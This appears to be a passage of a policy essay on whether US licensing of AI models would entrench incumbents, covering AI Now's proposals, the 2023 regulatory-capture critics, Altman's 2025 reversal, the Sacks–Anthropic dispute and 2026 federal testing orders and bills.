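The AI Now Institute's 2025 policy roadmap reaffirms the three principles of *Zero Trust AI Governance* and calls for AI applications to be tested before release. It would also ban base models from military systems, nuclear facilities and power grid management until they pass traditional engineering safety tests, which would amount to pre-market approval of base models for those uses. The roadmap would give existing enforcement agencies more money and technical staff, and require companies to let independent outsiders test their systems.

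The roadmap's structural remedies go well beyond the 2023 ban. AI Now would make the largest tech companies spin off their cloud businesses, stop chip designers from investing in AI developers, and keep companies that make base models out of other AI markets. Taken literally, the last rule would force OpenAI, which the 2023 ban barely affected, to choose between selling its models to other developers and running ChatGPT.

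Licensing has not been a visible priority for AI Now in 2026. None of the year's titles on its *Research* page mentions licenses. They cover data centers, nursing platforms and the security risks of AI agents, among other subjects. In November 2025, though, the institute published *Fission for Algorithms*, subtitled "the undermining of nuclear regulation in service of AI". The paper defended the regulation of nuclear power, which was Graham's example of a licensed industry when he questioned Altman.

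Kak told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that "we cannot be relying on fines, or certainly even on litigation," after the harm has happened (*As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate*, 2026). She was speaking after Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion to settle claims that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children. She called for "rules of the road" that deal with the companies' business model.

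## The charge of regulatory capture and what followed

An unlikely mix of groups shared AI Now's distrust of Altman's plan. During 2023, open-source developers, computer scientists, venture capitalists and free-market campaigners accused the leading AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, or warned that licensing would invite it. They wanted very different things from the government, and there is no sign that any of them got the idea from AI Now.

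### The critics of 2023

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai and an advocate of open-source models, worried more about political power than about lost business. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) attacks *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that made a qualified case for licensing. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is safe, just as no manufacturer can guarantee that a computer will never be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The developer's own staff would still have the full model, which would help them build the next one faster than outsiders could. Rivals would try to buy or steal access, and there would be a strong incentive to capture a licensing board that had the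 final say over who may build such models.

Howard would regulate high-risk uses, such as medicine, and make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He would leave development alone because he thinks a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he himself expects insiders to exploit powerful models and thieves to copy them, and either could happen before a rule about public use applied.

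Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubted that a government could enforce licensing. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so officials would have to monitor data centers, and the monitoring would have to become more intrusive each year as training got cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, could be trained for less than $1 million. Training it took 384 chips running for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At Amazon's rental prices of $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost between $800,000 and $2.3 million before any bulk discount. Their estimate is near the bottom of that range, but many organizations could afford even the top.

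Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing would gain a few years at most, and that the resulting concentration would create new dangers. Thousands of apps built on one model would share its security flaws, and companies using the same hiring model could all reject the same applicant. They preferred that academics, companies and nonprofits all develop and evaluate leading models. They accepted that open models need guardrails but had not yet said which.

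The investors were blunter. In September 2023 Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, got a conference audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). Benchmark had backed Tropos Networks, whose wireless equipment many mayors hoped to use for free public wi-fi. Gurley said Verizon and Comcast then lobbied for bills in Pennsylvania that protected them from such competition, and that similar rules spread to other states. He believed the leading AI companies were frightening officials about open-source models because those models threatened the companies most. Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist, warned of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Mollman points out that such investors may profit when the startups they fund can challenge the leaders. The Tropos story shows that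 incumbents lobby against newcomers, but it did not involve safety rules.

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, wanted the least new regulation. It asked agencies to enforce existing law and Congress not to create a license. AI Now also started with existing law, but as the first part of a much longer program. Americans for Prosperity also objected that a government able to license AI products could use that power to control speech. It wondered whether GIPPR, a chatbot from a conservative search engine, would ever get a license.

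These critics also disagreed about how secure the incumbents were. *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*, published by the technology blog Techdirt, relied on a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers. If the engineer was right, Altman had reason to seek government protection because the market would not provide it. AI Now believed nearly the opposite, that data and computing power already protected the leaders. A license would do far more damage to competition if rivals are catching up, as Techdirt thought, than if few rivals are left to keep out, as AI Now thought. So although both distrusted Altman, they do not really support each other's case.

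### How supporters of licensing replied

Supporters mostly promised to keep the license narrow. Microsoft said it wanted to cover only "the small number of AI models that are very advanced in their capabilities", though it admitted defining them would be one of the first difficulties. Hawley told Axios he imagined something closer to disclosure, with some guardrails a company would have to accept. Blumenthal said there was a way to let firms with fewer resources comply but did not describe it.

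Mitchell's idea of licensing individual developers was the most original. An engineer could presumably take such a license from a large company to a startup, so it would be less of a barrier than a license for each company or model. But a qualified engineer can still build a dangerous model. Mitchell also told The Verge that good regulation needs standards that companies cannot easily bend. She gave the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition firm that told police its algorithms were 100% accurate. Experts say that figure came from skewed tests.

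None of this answers Howard's main complaint, which was that licensing would keep the most powerful technology with the companies that had licenses. Licensing only the few most capable models would spare small firms the paperwork, but it would still have this effect.

### What AI policy experts feared

Most of the critics used "regulatory capture" to mean large firms asking for strict rules to keep small ones out. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study from a 2024 conference on AI and ethics, Wei, Ezell and colleagues complain that commentators often consider only this version. They also question the sincerity of businesspeople whose accusations of capture suit their own interests, citing Delangue and Andreessen as examples.

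Their definition of capture requires both a policy that goes against the public interest and evidence that industry influence brought it about, so a company that lobbies unsuccessfully for a bad rule does not meet it. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore too quick to write that the lobbying for licenses could itself be seen as capture.

Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. He spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with people at European organizations. He contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. He asked what the industry wanted, showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy, and asked which mattered most. Two co-authors then independently sorted the answers into categories.

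Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. The idea that companies use policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and in two of them the expert was skeptical. One thought AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not managed to commercialize their products. The other said the idea of such barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". However, a former congressional staffer described something close to entrenchment, saying that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend little extra while their competitors have to catch up.

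Experts mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials talk about, in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than any other method of influence. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13. But most did not think the industry had already captured US policy.

Seventeen interviews can show what well-placed people worried about, but not how often companies succeed. The experts were also guessing at the motives of firms that Wei did not interview, and the point about commercialization no longer holds now that AI companies have very large sales. Still, the study supports Myers West's 2023 warnings more than Delangue's. She predicted weak rules and complained that talk of AGI pushed accountability into the future, which is a form of agenda-setting.

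### Altman's reversal

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said, according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 119-143*.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, quotes a summary in which Altman rejects any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. The summary goes further than the exchange, because Cruz had asked about heavy-handed government approval. But a license is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not offer his 2023 licensing plan as a lighter alternative. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He thought some policy was good, but he had become more afraid that it "could go too far".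 He was open to the government adopting standards after the industry had worked out what they should be.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed with Altman and warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels". Two years earlier, Microsoft had proposed an agency to license the most capable models.

This counts against the view that Altman asked for licensing mainly to protect OpenAI. OpenAI was still a leader in 2025 and faced more rivals, so a licensing requirement that protected it should have been more valuable than before. But the evidence is not conclusive. Some of the new competition came from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which released open models, and a US license would have slowed OpenAI down without binding them. Congress was also unlikely to require one. Axios (2025) reported that the mood there had shifted dramatically toward little or no regulation.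 OpenAI might have stopped asking for something it still wanted but could not get, though that would better explain dropping the request than calling the idea "disastrous".

A simpler explanation is that companies try to influence whatever rules seem likely. This fits what Altman told reporters in September 2026, that when he first testified, "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, adds that while Altman was praising regulation in the Senate, OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act. The American license was only an idea, while the European law was on its way. Marcus, who had believed Altman in 2023, decided that Altman tells people what they want to hear. Mowshowitz's kinder guess was that Altman was representing his business and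 fitting in with the mood.

Kak gave AI Now's version of the charge in 2026, in remarks about OpenAI that the institute reposted. She said OpenAI had opposed some policies and candidates in the past, but public fear of AI had made it impossible for technology executives to oppose everything. Their next best move, she said, was to put themselves "in the driver's seat", and she thought all of them were doing it. She was talking about control over regulation in general and did not mention licenses.

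Kak's account fits the record better than the claim that OpenAI always wanted a license. However, it risks fitting any record, because a company can be said to want control over regulation whether it supports a rule or opposes it. The account does make one useful prediction, which is that companies will sound most enthusiastic about regulation when it is likely but still vague, and will start objecting once there is a text. Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025 and OpenAI's lobbying in Europe are consistent with that. Altman may also simply have changed his mind, as he told Schatz. OpenAI's motives do not settle what a license would do, since it could entrench even a company that never asked for it.

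### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then serving in the White House as President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, California's disclosure law for frontier developers. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also said Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, since so many were its customers.

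The exemption is a good answer to the charge, because a disclosure law aimed at the largest companies does little to keep anyone out of the market. The point about customers is weaker. Startups that build products on Claude are not the ones that would compete with it, so Anthropic could gain from helping its customers while hindering its competitors. Sacks was not a neutral critic either, given his background in startup investing. Anthropic's position does not fit neatly with the idea that companies follow the political mood. The company supported regulation when Washington had turned against it, although a law was already close to passing in California.

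### Federal testing in 2026

The federal government moved back toward reviewing models in 2026 but did not require a license. According to the consulting firm EY, on 5 May the Trump administration announced voluntary agreements under which several leading developers would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to frontier models before release.

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, whom the government helps select. The law firm Taft's *President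 Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

Industry had some success in softening the order. The administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and companies raised concerns about innovation, and the final version cut the review window from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), called the cut "a minor win for the tech industry and its advocates, like David Sacks". The cut weakened the policy, which is the kind of influence Wei's experts expected. Whether it amounts to capture depends on whether 90 days would have served the public better, which the cut alone does not show.

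Officials completed the voluntary framework by 1 August but did not publish it. They previewed it to selected technology companies, but generally not to smaller or open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing what it contains (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

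The groups have a point. OpenAI put its Astra model through the government's review before release, and Altman told Axios the process was productive, but a small developer could not look up the threshold. Most small developers will never build a model that meets it, so the harm falls mainly on the few challengers close to the frontier, including open-source ones. Kak warned Congress in 2023 that new frameworks tend to favor incumbents, and this one seems to have favored them even though it involves no license.

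### Bills in Congress

By September 2026 Cruz, who had asked Altman about heavy-handed approval the year before, was working with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the draft would legally require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. Companies could challenge a blocked release in court, and the bill would override state AI laws.

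A license requires a company to wait for government approval, while a blocking power would let it go ahead unless the government objected. A blocking power would be easier on a newcomer that is short of money, provided officials decide quickly.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. By the end of the month, the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

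Licensing then returned to Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals for a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

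As of 4 December 2026, no US law appears to require a developer to get a license for an AI model. The MONITOR Act is only a bill, the June order disclaims licensing, and the main state laws on frontier models cover disclosure, incident reports and audits.

In practice the difference may be smaller. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If developers already feel unable to release a model without the government's agreement, they face something like a license with unpublished criteria. That could favor incumbents more than a formal license would, because under a formal license a challenger could read the rules and appeal a refusal.
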